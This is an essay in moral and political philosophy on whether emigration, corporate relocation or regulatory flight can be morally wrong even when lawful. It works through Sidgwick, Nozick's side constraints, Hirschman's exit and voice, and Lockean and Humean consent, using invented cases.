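# Whether Lawfully Leaving a Jurisdiction Breaks Any Moral Constraint

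## What lawful exit is, and what would count as a constraint against it

People and companies can often escape a tax or regulation by moving, as when a person emigrates, a company changes its registered seat, or a factory reopens across a border. Such a move is a lawful exit if it breaks no law of any state concerned. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a lawful exit can still be morally wrong.

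The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, found no general agreement on whether people who emigrate by choice free themselves of every moral obligation to the community of their birth. In a footnote, he discussed an 1868 Act of the United States Congress that declared expatriation a natural and inherent right of all people. Perhaps Congress meant that a man with no debts or dependants, tied to his country only by patriotism, may leave whenever he finds it convenient. Sidgwick thought Europeans would accept that only with important limitations, but he admitted that he could state no generally accepted principle from which the limitations followed. Bertram (2016), in *Expatriation and duties to compatriots*, returned to the question for the case of wealthy tax exiles.

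Two things could resolve Sidgwick's difficulty. Someone may find the missing principle, or the sense that leaving should be limited may turn out to rest on something weaker than a duty.

Sidgwick found the policy question easier. In *The Elements of Politics*, he argued that states do well to let discontented members go if they leave the territory for good and break no special or temporary obligation. He imagined a group of collectivists leaving to found a colony in Africa. He thought nobody would seriously oppose them, though a state with compulsory military service might make them finish their terms first. This is advice to governments and doesn't settle what the emigrant owes, but the two conditions, that people really go and that they leave no obligation unmet, also matter for the moral question.

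### Kinds of exit, and three cases

Tax evasion means not paying tax that one legally owes. It is unlawful, so it cannot count as lawful exit. Tax avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs to owe less tax, in a way lawmakers did not intend. Much avoidance involves no move, since people can also lower their tax at home by using a trust or timing a loss. Philosophers and lawyers dispute whether anyone must respect lawmakers' intent as well as the law's wording.

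A lawful exit is genuine if the person or the real activity moves. It is a paper exit if the activity stays and only the legal form moves, such as the registered seat, the ownership of patents or the booking of profits. Regulatory flight means moving an activity to a place where the rule that restricts it does not apply. Three invented cases cover these kinds of exit.

The founder built a business and holds shares with an untaxed gain of 100 million. The home state taxes such gains only when the owner sells. Before selling, the founder moves with their family to a country with a much lower tax and sells the shares there.

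The company moves its legal seat and patents to a low-tax country on paper, but its staff, plant and customers stay where they were. The business at home now pays licence fees to the foreign owner of the patents, and those fees reduce its taxable profit.

A factory is subject to an emissions rule in one state. Its owner moves it just across a border river, where no such rule applies, but its pollution still reaches the first state.

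The founder and the plant both make a genuine exit, and the plant's move is also regulatory flight. The company makes a paper exit. It does badly on Sidgwick's first condition because it has not left the territory. It looks more like the landowner in the same chapter who wants to secede from the state with his land. Sidgwick thought few people would grant the landowner that right. Unlike the landowner, the company still obeys local labour and planning law, but on tax it has come close to seceding while staying where it is.

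Whether a departure counts as evasion or lawful exit depends on what the person already owes, and states can change what that is. They can, for example, charge an exit tax, a one-off tax on untaxed gains when a person or company leaves. As the legal scholar Sam explains in *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation*, American law imposes one on certain wealthy people who expatriate, taxing their gains as if they had sold their assets at market price on departure. Under such a law, a founder who leaves and hides the shares commits tax evasion, while one who pays the tax exits lawfully but with much less profit.

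Sidgwick's *Elements of Politics* contains a military version of the same problem, the "evasive emigrant" who goes abroad to escape conscription. Sidgwick doubted that a state should do more than announce a penalty for him if he returns. Other states may take him in as a member, but they cannot claim to shield him from that penalty. His emigration is unlawful, whereas the founder is more like a boy who lawfully moved away a year before a call-up that his parents could see coming.

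### The legal right to leave

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own (Article 13(2)), and forbids states to deny anyone the right to change nationality (Article 15(2)). Sam treats these as a single right to emigrate, which nearly all states honour in practice and many lawyers regard as binding. For tax purposes, the founder usually need only move abroad, because most states tax people by residence. The United States, however, taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American founder would also have to give up citizenship.

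The American Act of 1868 put into law a position the United States had already taken in the War of 1812. Britain held that its subjects could not give up their duties to the Crown at will, so, as Bertram recounts, it claimed that the Royal Navy could still conscript men who had declared themselves American. This early dispute over the right concerned people who had already left and whom their old state wanted back. Most readers today will side with the sailors, but it is less obvious that the same principle covers someone who wants to keep a capital gain.

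Neither article of the Declaration covers the company or the plant, because both articles concern persons. Sam observes that international law does not appear to require states to let capital leave untaxed and unregulated. States mostly allow it anyway, partly because they expect to gain from open borders and partly, he suggests, because they have come to respect the movement of money as they respect people's freedom to leave. He adds that a right to move one's capital can hardly be wider than the right to move one's own body. If he is right, any limit on the founder applies at least as firmly to the company.

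### Why the law does not settle the matter

Jonathan (2012) argues in *Morality and the Law*, a University of Nottingham blog post, that the law does not decide what is wrong. The British press had taken up several celebrities' tax arrangements that year, and a common defence was that the law allowed them. The post answers that a man who attends a sombre politician's funeral in nothing but Union Jack underpants breaks no law but still does wrong. The Nuremberg Laws made sex between Germans and Jews a crime, yet the couples who broke them did nothing wrong. Politicians also often argue for a new law on the ground that the conduct is already wrong, which would make no sense if the law decided what was wrong.

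A defender of the founder cannot show that leaving is morally permissible just by citing the human right to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* distinguishes two kinds of right. A liberty-right to do something is the absence of any duty not to do it. A claim-right is a claim on others, here a claim that they not interfere. Article 13(2) gives people a claim-right against governments, which must not stop them from leaving, but people may still have a duty to stay, or to pay before they go. Similarly, a grown son may wrong his ailing mother if he stops visiting her, even though nobody may force him to visit.

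An act can be wrong even if no state may prevent it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Nozick (1974) traced the legitimacy of the state's basic coercive power to "the moral prohibitions it is permissible to enforce", which leaves room for other prohibitions that nobody may enforce. In a late book, he described several layers of ethics and held that a society should enforce only the lowest, respect for people's negative rights (rights that others not do certain things to them).

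Nozick's readers disagree about whether a *right* in his sense can be unenforceable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rights he means as enforceable claims. *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice* first reads him as treating rights simply as duties owed to the holder, enforceable or not, and then qualifies that reading. The disagreement matters for emigrants because if every right is enforceable, and no state may stop the founder or make the founder pay, then the founder's departure violates nobody's rights. Anyone who still calls it wrong would need a reason other than a rights violation.

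The reverse inference also fails, because a state may be entitled to charge an exit tax even if leaving isn't wrong. States tax wages and bread, for example, and it isn't wrong to earn wages or eat bread.

### Constraints, reasons and criticism of character

"Side constraint" is Nozick's term for a moral limit on what one may do to others, which holds even when crossing it would bring about more good. The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022), an introduction to his thought, explains that a person alone in the universe could do whatever physics allowed, and that morality comes into play only with other people. Suppose a murderer is about to kill three people, and a bystander can stop him only by killing a fourth, who is innocent. On Nozick's view the bystander must not do it, although three deaths are worse than one, because the constraint limits his own actions rather than giving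 him the goal of minimizing killings. In a milder, everyday example from Preston-Roedder's *Civic Trust*, we may not steal a wallet, even to donate the contents to famine relief.

Nozick's argument for such limits starts from the separateness of persons. Someone may accept pain at the dentist for a greater benefit later, because both fall within one life. Society has no single life of this kind, so making one person bear a loss for the greater good of others simply uses that person for their benefit. Nozick linked this to a principle from Kant, which Taylor quotes in *A Kantian Defense of Self-Ownership*, that individuals are ends and others may not sacrifice or use them for further purposes without their consent.

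Complaints about people who leave often fail to distinguish between a constraint against the act, a reason to be weighed, and a criticism of character. Changing the founder's case shows the difference. Suppose the founder will give all the tax saved to famine relief, where it will do far more good than it would have done in the home treasury. If leaving breaks a side constraint, the gift does not justify it, just as it would not justify the wallet thief's theft. If the claims of compatriots are only a reason to stay, the good done by the gift may well outweigh them. And if the complaint is that rich emigrants are greedy, it does not apply to this founder.

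Sidgwick distinguished strict duty from other grounds for praise and blame. He reported that people commonly think everyone is strictly bound to avoid harming others, to repair the harm they do, and to help when helping takes little sacrifice. People also praise those who serve their country beyond what the law requires, and censure rich people who are "manifest drones". Much of the anger at tax exiles may be censure of this last kind, which can be sincere without showing that the exiles broke a constraint.

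Some moral philosophers think constraints are absolute, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011), while others think they can give way when nothing else will avert a catastrophe. Nozick left open a possible exception for "catastrophic moral horror", but critics doubt that he justified even that much strictness. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) finds an illicit slide in his chapter from "to some extent" to "entirely". It argues that the separateness of people may show that we cannot freely trade one person's losses against another's gains, but not that we may never do so. A constraint against lawful exit need not be absolute. Companies don't move patent portfolios to avert catastrophes, so the constraint would only have to hold against the ordinary benefits for which people and companies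 leave.

It takes little argument to show that the founder violates none of the rights on Nozick's own list. On his account, the rights people have before any agreement are negative, and a positive duty to supply something arises only from a special dealing between the parties, most often a contract. He also thought it wrong to seize the fruits of a person's labour. But someone can accept his account of how constraints work and reject his list of rights. A person who believes citizens owe one another a fair share of what they jointly produce can hold that duty as a side constraint, and will judge the founder differently.

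Nozick also allowed that people may sometimes cross another's moral boundary without consent, provided that they fully compensate the person. If a departure wrongs those who stay only by causing them a loss that money can make good, paying an exit tax may remove the wrong, but it will not if the departure wrongs them in some other way, as a betrayal might.

### Four questions for any proposed constraint

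Anyone who claims that lawful exit breaks a constraint has to answer four questions.

1. To whom does the person who leaves owe the duty?
2. What grounds it?
3. Does that ground survive a lawful departure?
4. Is it a constraint or only a reason?

A side constraint limits what one may do to others, so the answer to question 1 has to identify who is owed the duty. The plant's duty is easily traced to the people on the near bank, who breathe what it emits. It is harder to say who is owed the company's duty. It might be owed to the state as an institution, to the taxpayers who make up the shortfall, or to the people who lose a public service if nobody does.

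Sidgwick's four categories of duties of benevolence suggest possible grounds for a constraint: ties that people do not choose, among which he counted kinship and in most cases citizenship; ties that they do choose, such as friendship; services received; and special need. The duty not to harm is a fifth possible ground. Sidgwick also thought it unclear whether citizens are ever morally bound to more than certain duties fixed by law or the constitution. Given that doubt, the burden of argument is on whoever proposes the constraint, because a person who leaves lawfully has by definition met the legal duties.

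Many proposals will run into trouble at question 3. The duty to obey the law, for example, cannot rest on citizenship because, as Sidgwick noted, it binds foreign residents as much as citizens. It seems to rest largely on being in the jurisdiction, so for the founder it mostly lapses at the border. The founder still owes last year's unpaid income tax, because that duty is grounded in something that has already happened. The company's staff and plant have not moved, so a duty grounded in its presence, or in the roads and courts it still uses, is as strong after the paper exit as before.

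We can answer question 4 by seeing what defeats the duty. If a better job abroad, a sick parent, or a dislike of the winters is enough to make the founder's departure permissible, then the duty is only a reason, and a large enough tax saving might defeat it too.

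## What leaving does to those who stay: Hirschman on exit, voice and loyalty

If the founder's departure wrongs anyone, it probably wrongs the people who stay behind. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known account of how departures affect them in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). He wanted to know what makes firms, organisations and states recover from decline. He was not asking what their members owe one another, though people often quote him as if he were.

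### How exit and voice work

When a firm's products or a town's schools get worse, customers and parents can leave, which Hirschman called exit. Or they can use voice, which he defined as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from" a bad state of affairs (quoted in Helper). Exit needs no coordination, because each customer can buy elsewhere, and the managers see sales fall. *Models of Man and Models of Policy* points out that this signal can be ambiguous, because managers may not know what the customers disliked. Voice takes more effort and often needs allies, but people who complain can explain what went wrong and what would fix it.

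Managers respond to whichever signal can hurt them. A firm with many competitors can watch its sales and improve when they drop. A monopoly's customers have nowhere else to go, so the monopoly does better with some way of hearing complaints. The political scientist Schoppa (2022) explains in *Taking Voice Seriously* that Hirschman worried most about organisations between these extremes. If all three carmakers in a market sell unsafe cars, customers who switch between them do little to make any of them improve.

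Exit can also weaken voice, as Hirschman saw in the Nigerian railways of the 1960s. Trucks were taking traffic from the railways even though the roads were poor and the northern peanut farms were 800 miles from the ports. Losing customers did not push the railways to improve. It did them no harm because the state propped them up, according to an article excerpted in skybrian's *Exit, voice, or loyalty… what should we do when things go wrong?*. Angry customers could have hurt the railways by lobbying the government, but those customers had switched to trucks. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* quotes Hirschman calling these customers "the most aroused and potentially most vocal customers".

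The case depends both on the managers not suffering from exit and on the shippers who left being the ones most likely to have complained. If lost revenue had hurt the railways, the same departures might have forced them to improve. Some managers are even glad to see people go. Peter Levine (2013), in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, gives the examples of a cable monopoly that prefers its angriest customers to leave and dictatorships that encourage their toughest dissidents to go into exile.

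Hirschman found a similar pattern in American ideas of success, in which a talented person rises by leaving a poor neighbourhood. The black power movement objected that this took promising people away from the group and weakened what the rest could do together. Hirschman took the objection seriously but thought disadvantaged groups usually need both individual exit and collective effort.

### Loyalty, and goods that people cannot fully leave

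Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is a feeling of attachment to an organisation. Zhang, in a review of the book, explains that loyalty makes leaving harder, so members stay for a while with an organisation that is failing them, which gives voice time to work. Zhang describes this loyalty as calculated, as distinct from faith.

Schoppa reports that the political theorist Brian Barry called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler" which could account for almost any outcome. Barry also objected that exit and voice are separate decisions, since a person can protest and leave, or stay and keep quiet.

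Hirschman used "loyalty" to describe what people feel and how it affects their behaviour, so the word can mislead in a moral argument. A state is fortunate if its richest citizens feel attached to it, but those who don't aren't necessarily failing in a duty. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) later suggested that states can win loyalty by offering peace, human rights or a fairly equal distribution of income. On that view, the state is partly responsible for making people want to stay.

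Hirschman thought exit from public goods, which one person can enjoy without depriving anyone else, was peculiar because it is often incomplete. A customer who changes brands of toothpaste has finished with the old one, but a parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people educated in the public schools, and so still has a reason to care how good those schools are.

The company is in the parent's position, because it still depends on courts, roads and schools that it now does less to pay for. The founder has left much more completely, though they may still have elderly parents in the home country's hospitals. Hirschman observed that the emigrants who settled America soon cared little about the communities they had left, and the same will probably be true of many founders.

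### Emigration and movable wealth

In his 1978 article, which is mainly about states, Hirschman found that departures could help those who stayed as well as hurt them. As European trade grew in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, more wealth took forms that could cross a border. Montesquieu welcomed this because merchants could now send money abroad by bill of exchange, a written order for payment, so rulers could no longer seize it at will and had to govern more wisely. Adam Smith thought that landowners were tied to the country where their land lay, whereas "the proprietor of stock is properly a citizen of the world" and would take his capital out of a country with intrusive tax inspectors. Smith added that this would end the industry the capital had supported, a loss that falls partly on people who stay. David Hume was harsher about the holders of the public debt, who could live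 on their income wherever they liked and had no connection with the state.

By the 1970s, Hirschman believed, the restraint on rulers that Montesquieu and Smith had praised had become a serious menace. Capital still sometimes fled arbitrary rulers, but it often left countries that planned to tax the privileges of the rich or share the gains of growth more fairly. Capital flight made such reforms more expensive, and the fear of it could stop them. Moving money abroad can protect a merchant from a grasping king or a rich family from an elected parliament's taxes, so we need some view of which taxes are just before we can welcome it in one case and regret it in the other.

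The pressure also falls more heavily on small states, because a large neighbour can easily absorb money and skilled people whose loss badly hurts a small state. In the largest countries, owners of capital may feel they have nowhere else to go. Hirschman expected them to use voice instead, defending their interests in public and making concessions where reform was plainly necessary.

Mass emigration had different effects again. The Europeans who sailed to America in the nineteenth century included many actual or potential socialists, anarchists and reformers. Hirschman cited a study of Italy before the First World War that found an inverse relationship between emigration and the socialist vote. As in the railway case, the loudest critics seem to have left. But many of the countries they left were giving more people the vote in these years, and Hirschman suggested that emigration may have made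 it safe to do so. The suggestion was speculative, and he had looked for historians of migration who had considered it and found none.

Emigration can also frighten a government into action. From 1956 to 1961, about 15 people in every thousand left Ireland each year, and in 1958 the country adopted a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman left open whether the plan or Britain's economic troubles caused the fall. East Germany, which was losing people to West Germany, built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Emigrants from both countries put pressure on the state they left, but they could not control whether it responded by reforming or by stopping others from leaving.

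### The threat to leave

Threatening to leave and leaving are separate acts, and either can happen without the other. Hirschman thought the threat often made voice more effective. Thierer quotes him in *Voice, Exit, and Innovation* as saying that the chances for voice improve if it is "backed up by the threat of exit", even when everyone merely understands that exit is possible.

In politics this help goes mostly to people who can move. Schoppa describes a formal model by the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder. A government takes something from a citizen, who can leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives it back only if the citizen would rather leave than accept the loss, and the government values the citizen's staying more than what it took. Such a citizen may not need to protest at all. Their example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40%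 of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic cabinets kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have taken its capital abroad. Workers who cannot easily move cannot put the same pressure on a government that taxes wages.

The founder's case shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose the founder would owe 30 million in tax on the gain at home and 5 million abroad, and moving would cost another 5 million in money and inconvenience. Leaving would then cost 10 million in all, so the founder would rather stay and pay 9 million, and the treasury would rather have 9 million than nothing. If both consider only this one bill, the threat to leave can save the founder 21 million, while a nurse who can't move pays the full rate. Other taxpayers must make up the 21 million, or public services must do without it.

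Sam takes a general argument about this kind of bargaining from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who opposed a constitutional right to secede because a province could threaten to break away whenever a national decision went against it. Sam argues that emigration can work similarly. If powerful people and firms can leave free of charge, each has a limited veto and a reason to hold out for more than a fair share. That makes compromise slower and may end in deadlock. Even without deadlock, political decisions come to depend more on economic power than on popular support, much as they would in a market. Mobile people may also back risky policies, keeping the gains if the policies succeed and leaving to avoid the losses if they fail. Sam's remedy is a tax that continues after departure, so that leaving no longer frees people from policies adopted while they were members.

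Sunstein himself doubted that the argument applied to emigrants, because they are not organised the way a province is. Sam answers that a company the size of Amazon can make a credible threat alone, and that rich people already combine to lobby for other things. He adds that a sensible government treats a series of departures as a warning that similar people will follow, so those who leave early bargain on behalf of those who might leave later.

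This last reply is plausible as a prediction, but it is a poor reason to blame an individual. A founder who leaves quietly may unintentionally give every rich person still in the country more bargaining power. A founder who leaves to get married may do the same if the finance ministry misreads the reason. Sam's argument is about which rules a democracy should have and, as with the exit tax, it doesn't settle whether leaving is wrong.

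Even if citizens can leave without wronging those who stay, a threat to leave needs its own justification, because people may not always threaten what they may lawfully and decently do. In blackmail, for example, I may be free to reveal a true but embarrassing fact about you, and free to keep quiet, but I may not sell you my silence. Still, much ordinary negotiation consists of saying that one may go elsewhere, and a nurse with an offer from another hospital can ask for a raise without wronging anybody.

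Whether a threat to leave is acceptable depends largely on what the person demands. If the founder tells a parliamentary committee that they will emigrate if the rate goes up, and means it, legislators learn something they need to know when setting a rate for everyone. A founder who privately asks the minister for a personal exemption, however, is using the treasury's dependence on their taxes to shift a cost onto others. Sunstein objected in particular to threats based on power over matters unrelated to the question at issue. A company that offers to keep its factory open if the government drops an inquiry into one of its directors comes close to blackmail. A founder who threatens to leave but has no intention of going deceives the people who have to make a decision.

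The plant's case is worse because the threatened act may itself be wrong. Its owner can threaten to move the factory across the river unless the home government relaxes the emissions rule. After the move, the people on the near bank would lose the jobs and still breathe the smoke. If sending them the smoke wrongs them, announcing it in advance does not make it a legitimate threat to bargain with.

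The nurse's evidence to the committee would carry less weight than the founder's, so someone might object that even the founder's honest evidence is unfair. This inequality is a good reason to limit what threats can achieve. But strikers also withhold something that others need, and most of us don't think a strike for decent pay wrongs the public merely because some workers have more leverage than others. A threat wrongs people when it takes something they had a fair claim to keep. We can use Hirschman's theory to see who has leverage, but we need a theory of justice to identify those claims.

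### Would easier exit for everyone help?

If the trouble is that only some people can leave, one answer is to let more people leave. Schoppa attributes this view to Mark Warren, a political theorist who thinks most democratic theorists have focused too much on voice. Warren argues that in a large state, people with education, time and organisation get heard, while those without them are left silent. He would give every citizen vouchers for schools and health care, so that providers have to find out what poorer people want. Robert Taylor extends the idea to local government. He wants municipalities to compete for residents, and he wants poorer people to receive money and information so that they can move too.

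The legal scholar Ilya Somin (2020), in *Why Digital Exit Rights Are Not Enough*, defends "foot voting", or choosing a government by choosing where to live. He argues that emigration is probably the only political choice available to the roughly one-third of the world's population under authoritarian rule. He also thinks Hirschman's worry about lost voice applies only in the narrow case where those who leave could force through reforms that others could not, prefer leaving even though their protests would probably succeed, and have ways out that the others lack. Somin doubts that the first two conditions often hold together, because people who can get what they want by speaking have little reason to move.

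That understates the time and effort that speaking up takes. A parent may be able to rescue a failing school with five years of meetings, but by then the child will have left it. The parent would do all the work of the campaign, and most of the benefit would go to other families. Moving the child may be the sensible choice even if the campaign would have worked. Somin has a better reply. He cites peer-reviewed studies which found that school vouchers improved the public schools that some pupils left behind. If so, those schools responded to competition by improving, unlike the Nigerian railways in Hirschman's example.

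Schoppa thinks Warren and the formal modellers neglect half of Hirschman's argument. They explain how exit gives people power but take for granted that groups with a voice already exist. Schoppa argues that such groups form more readily when people have no way out. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, nobody can escape by buying something else, so people who would normally let others protest have a reason to join in. Neighbours also find it easier to organise when they have known one another for years, which is more likely where few people move away. A government can learn from even the first signs of protest that it has gone too far, before anyone is strong enough to overthrow it.

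Schoppa therefore expects governments to respond well when leaving is very easy, and again when it is nearly impossible. In between, leaving is too hard for many people to use it to put pressure on the government, but easy enough to reduce the number of protesters, and discontented people may neither leave nor protest. He suspects that many voucher schemes would fall in this middle range, since most families have only a few schools or hospitals within reach. His curves illustrate an argument and are not fitted to data, and he calls for experiments and observational studies to settle the matter. For now, the voucher studies are a real difficulty for his argument about schools, but we can learn little from them about what happens when the very rich leave a country.

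Warren's proposal doesn't help the founder much either. Warren defends exit that public policy makes available to both poor and rich citizens. The founder has an exit option that the nurse lacks, and Warren wants to remove that inequality.

### Does the founder have a duty to stay and speak?

If the founder leaves without making any threats, the treasury loses revenue and the country may lose a voice. How much the lost voice matters depends on what the founder used and campaigned for. Other patients are worse off if the founder relied on the local hospital and campaigned to improve it, but they may lose little if the founder used private clinics and lobbied for lower taxes on capital gains.

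The effects also don't depend on why the founder left. Someone with the same fortune who emigrates to live near a grandchild takes away the same revenue and the same voice. If those effects were enough to make leaving wrong, this departure would be wrong too, and few people think it is.

A duty to use one's voice would not obviously be a duty to stay, either. Suppose an equally rich neighbour stays and pays every tax, but never votes or complains. That neighbour contributes no more voice than the founder does after leaving. The founder might contribute more, since, as Barry pointed out, people can keep arguing after they leave.

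There are still good reasons to stay and speak. Levine thinks doing so is sometimes the more honourable choice, though he allows that conscience can require resignation or exile, and Hirschman himself escaped tyranny by leaving. Speaking up may also be worth something to the speaker. In a later survey, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman argued that the cost of a public good is harder to separate from its value when people are striving for a policy than when they are paying for a park. Levine quotes Hannah Arendt's remark that Americans of the Revolutionary era found happiness in public business that they could find nowhere else. A founder who ignores these reasons may be missing something, or may be rather selfish, but neither fault amounts to breaking a side constraint.

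When the peanut shippers switched to trucks, they took away pressure that might have improved the railway for everyone still using it. That is the harm Hirschman described, yet nobody would say the shippers were obliged to keep using a bad railway. Anyone who thinks the founder was obliged to stay has to explain how the founder's case differs. The shippers were only customers, whereas the founder belonged to a political community, went to its schools, and may owe its poorer members a share of what the business earned.

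## Consent, promises and membership: whether the tie itself binds those who leave

The peanut shippers never agreed to keep using the railway, but citizens may have agreed to more than customers have. According to an old argument, anyone who goes on living in a country thereby agrees to obey its laws. If the founder made such an agreement, leaving might break it.

### Socrates and the Laws of Athens

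Plato's *Crito* gives an early version of the argument. Socrates, in prison under sentence of death, imagines the Laws of Athens questioning him about his friend Crito's plan to pay for his escape. They remind him that any Athenian who has come of age, seen how the city works and disliked it "may go where he pleases and take his goods with him". They argue that anyone who knows all this and stays has made an implied contract to obey them, unless he can persuade them that they are wrong.

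Socrates had accepted these terms more plainly than most. His children were born in Athens, and apart from military service he had left the city only once, for the games at the Isthmus. At his trial he could have proposed banishment as the penalty, and the city would have let him go. Escaping now would break an agreement he had been able to reconsider for seventy years.

By the speech's reasoning, Socrates would be wrong to escape, but the founder may leave with all their property. A court has already sentenced Socrates, so he would be evading an obligation that has fallen due. An emigrant who hides shares from an exit tax does the same. A founder who leaves before the state has any claim on the gain is more like Socrates if he had moved to Crete in middle age.

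The Laws tell Socrates that he was free to leave throughout those seventy years, so their offer must have stayed open. This counts against reading it as a single chance to leave at the start of adult life, which the founder would have let pass decades ago.

### Locke's two kinds of consent

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke held that nobody is born a subject. A father's promise cannot bind his son, and only people's own consent can put them under a government. Since few people ever declare their consent, Locke added that they can give it tacitly by owning or enjoying any part of a country. Even a traveller with "a lodging only for a week" consents in this way. Simmons (2012) points out in *"Denisons" and "Aliens"* that this addition considerably complicates what had looked like a simple theory.

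Locke wrote that the obligation created by tacit consent "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of the land. In his view, an owner who sells or gives away his land is free to join another commonwealth or start a new one in empty country.

He made an exception for people who had joined a commonwealth by express declaration. He held that they are "perpetually and indispensably obliged" to remain its subjects, unless a calamity dissolves the government or a public act cuts them off from membership.

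An immigrant who swore an oath of citizenship has clearly given express consent, but the founder, born in the country, may never have sworn anything. Davis (2017) argues in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* that express consent in Locke comes chiefly from seeking to vote, so the founder might have consented by registering for an election. Even then, the founder may be free to move. *Locke on consent, membership and emigration* (2019) argues that Locke restricted changes of membership but not relocation. On that reading, the founder can live abroad permanently while keeping their nationality.

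An American founder must also give up citizenship, and so needs one of Locke's two ways out. The public act seems to be available, because a state that accepts a renunciation and removes the person from its rolls has itself ended the membership. This also fits how promises normally work, since the recipient of a promise can release the person who made it.

### The sleeping passenger

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, denied that staying usually shows consent. A poor peasant or artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Saying that he consents by staying is like saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep, and would drown if he jumped off, consents to the captain's authority by remaining on board. Hume added that most people think they owe allegiance by birth, so they do not see themselves as choosing anything.

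Hume thought that if large numbers of subjects were emigrating, a prince could justly stop them to prevent the depopulation of his kingdom. He also thought that a prince who still claimed emigrants as his subjects after they had settled an uninhabited region would only be following the common ideas of mankind. Allegiance therefore needed some foundation other than consent. Hume's objection gives the founder little support, because rejecting the agreement also removes the permission to leave that came with it.

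The ship analogy fits the founder poorly, however. The founder has money, advisers and a choice of countries, so staying is much better evidence of consent for the founder than for the artisan. The argument that residence implies consent is therefore most convincing for the people who can most easily leave, but it stops applying to them once they leave.

Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, tries to answer Hume by giving the passenger an alternative to the ocean. Everyone would have the opportunity to acquire a plot of land and declare it a one-person state, so anyone who disliked the existing governments could withdraw there. He admits that many people would find life there far worse than life in society. For them, residence shows consent only if they can choose among a wide range of societies and have the means to move and do well in them. Sam summarises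 Otsuka as claiming that a state can infer consent from residence only if there is a background right of emigration.

In *Libertarianism without inequality (5)*, Bertram (2003) noted the awkward implication that perhaps no real state has legitimate authority over its citizens, since none gives them such a range of choices. Otsuka replied in the comments that actual states do systematically violate people's right not to be governed without their consent. He denied that everyone could therefore stop obeying, because the resulting anarchy would be worse.

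### Why leaving cannot break an agreement made by staying

Staying can count as agreement only if people can also decline, and the only way to decline is to leave. If leaving broke the agreement, nobody could decline, so staying would not count as agreement. An agreement that people make by staying therefore cannot include a duty to stay.

An agreement can set a condition on leaving, as a lease can require a month's notice. *Consent by Residence* (Puryear 2019) adapts an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer, in which a host announces that guests who stay past ten o'clock agree to help pay for the cleaning. A guest who is still there at half past ten has to pay, even if they lost track of time. A guest who leaves at nine owes nothing. If the host never made an announcement, a guest who leaves at midnight owes nothing either.

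The founder certainly stayed late, but the home state announced only that residents pay tax when they sell. If it wants to tax the gain when an owner leaves, it can pass an exit tax and let people decide whether to remain on those terms. There is some limit to what it can charge, since an exit tax of nearly everything a person owns would leave them, like the passenger on Hume's ship, with no real choice about staying.

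Puryear doesn't think consent requires the ability to leave. He borrows Locke's example of a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. The man stays willingly even though he couldn't leave. Puryear thinks most residents of liberal democracies similarly want to be where they are, and that this makes their residence voluntary. If he is right, a state could forbid emigration and still have the consent of its contented residents.

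That would weaken Otsuka's claim, but it does not help hold the founder to an agreement. Puryear accepts that if the man in the room decided to leave, he would no longer be staying voluntarily. A founder who has decided to leave is in the same position. Puryear also thinks that residents promise to obey the law, but a founder who leaves lawfully keeps that promise.

### Promises that survive departure

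The argument so far covers only what people agree to by staying. Locke thought people must keep whatever promises they themselves make, and many promises have nothing to do with where the promiser lives.

Suppose a state pays for a student's medical training, and she agrees in return to work for five years in a rural hospital. She leaves the country after two. The state has a claim against her because she signed the agreement, and leaving does not change that. If the agreement let her choose between working and repaying the money, she can repay it and has kept her word. But if she promised the work, and repayment is only what a court would order when she failed to do it, then repaying compensates for the breach but does not undo it, because the hospital was relying on having a doctor.

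Conditions can attach to property in the same way. Otsuka describes a farmer who buys her land on condition that she give half of each harvest to the needy. He thinks the state does no wrong by making her give it, because it is enforcing a contract she entered voluntarily. She would still be bound by the condition if she moved abroad and had the whole crop shipped to her.

An emigrant who breaks a promise that courts will enforce may not be leaving lawfully. Promises that courts won't enforce are harder cases. Suppose a regional government gave the company 20 million towards its plant, with a clawback clause requiring repayment if the company cut jobs within five years. To get the grant, the directors also promised that profits from the plant's inventions would stay taxable in the region for ten years, but the lawyers left this promise out of the contract. In the sixth year, the company moves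 its patents abroad.

Perhaps no court could recover anything, so the exit is lawful, but it still breaks a moral constraint because the company has broken a promise on which the region relied. The company owes the regional government a duty to keep that promise, and moving the patents does not cancel it. The directors could not justify breaking the promise just by showing that the money would do somewhat more good elsewhere, because a promise that can be broken whenever something better comes along isn't worth much to the person who receives it.

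Critics of emigrants sometimes mistake a stated intention for a promise. A founder who tells a newspaper "I'll never leave" hasn't promised anyone anything, but would be making a promise by saying the same thing to a minister in exchange for a grant. Pressure can also undermine consent. If a state made every child sign up to thirty years' residence before starting secondary school, signing would involve very little consent.

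Sam (2021), in *The Right of Exit*, imagines Texan oil tycoons who renounce their citizenship after a tax rise. He lists the money the United States had spent on their education and on subsidies to their businesses among the country's losses. The tycoons may have agreed to conditions when they accepted the subsidies, and those conditions would still bind them. But they were schooled as children, when they could not have agreed to any terms, so if they owe anything for their education, it is because they benefited from it and not because they promised.

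### Membership as a source of duty

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for consent, because many of our most serious duties arise without it. The Laws in the *Crito* also tell Socrates that they are like parents to him. They say that they regulated his parents' marriage and directed his father to educate him, and that he should honour his country even more than his mother and father. Hume reported that people almost everywhere suppose they are born owing obedience to a ruler, just as they are born owing duties to their parents.

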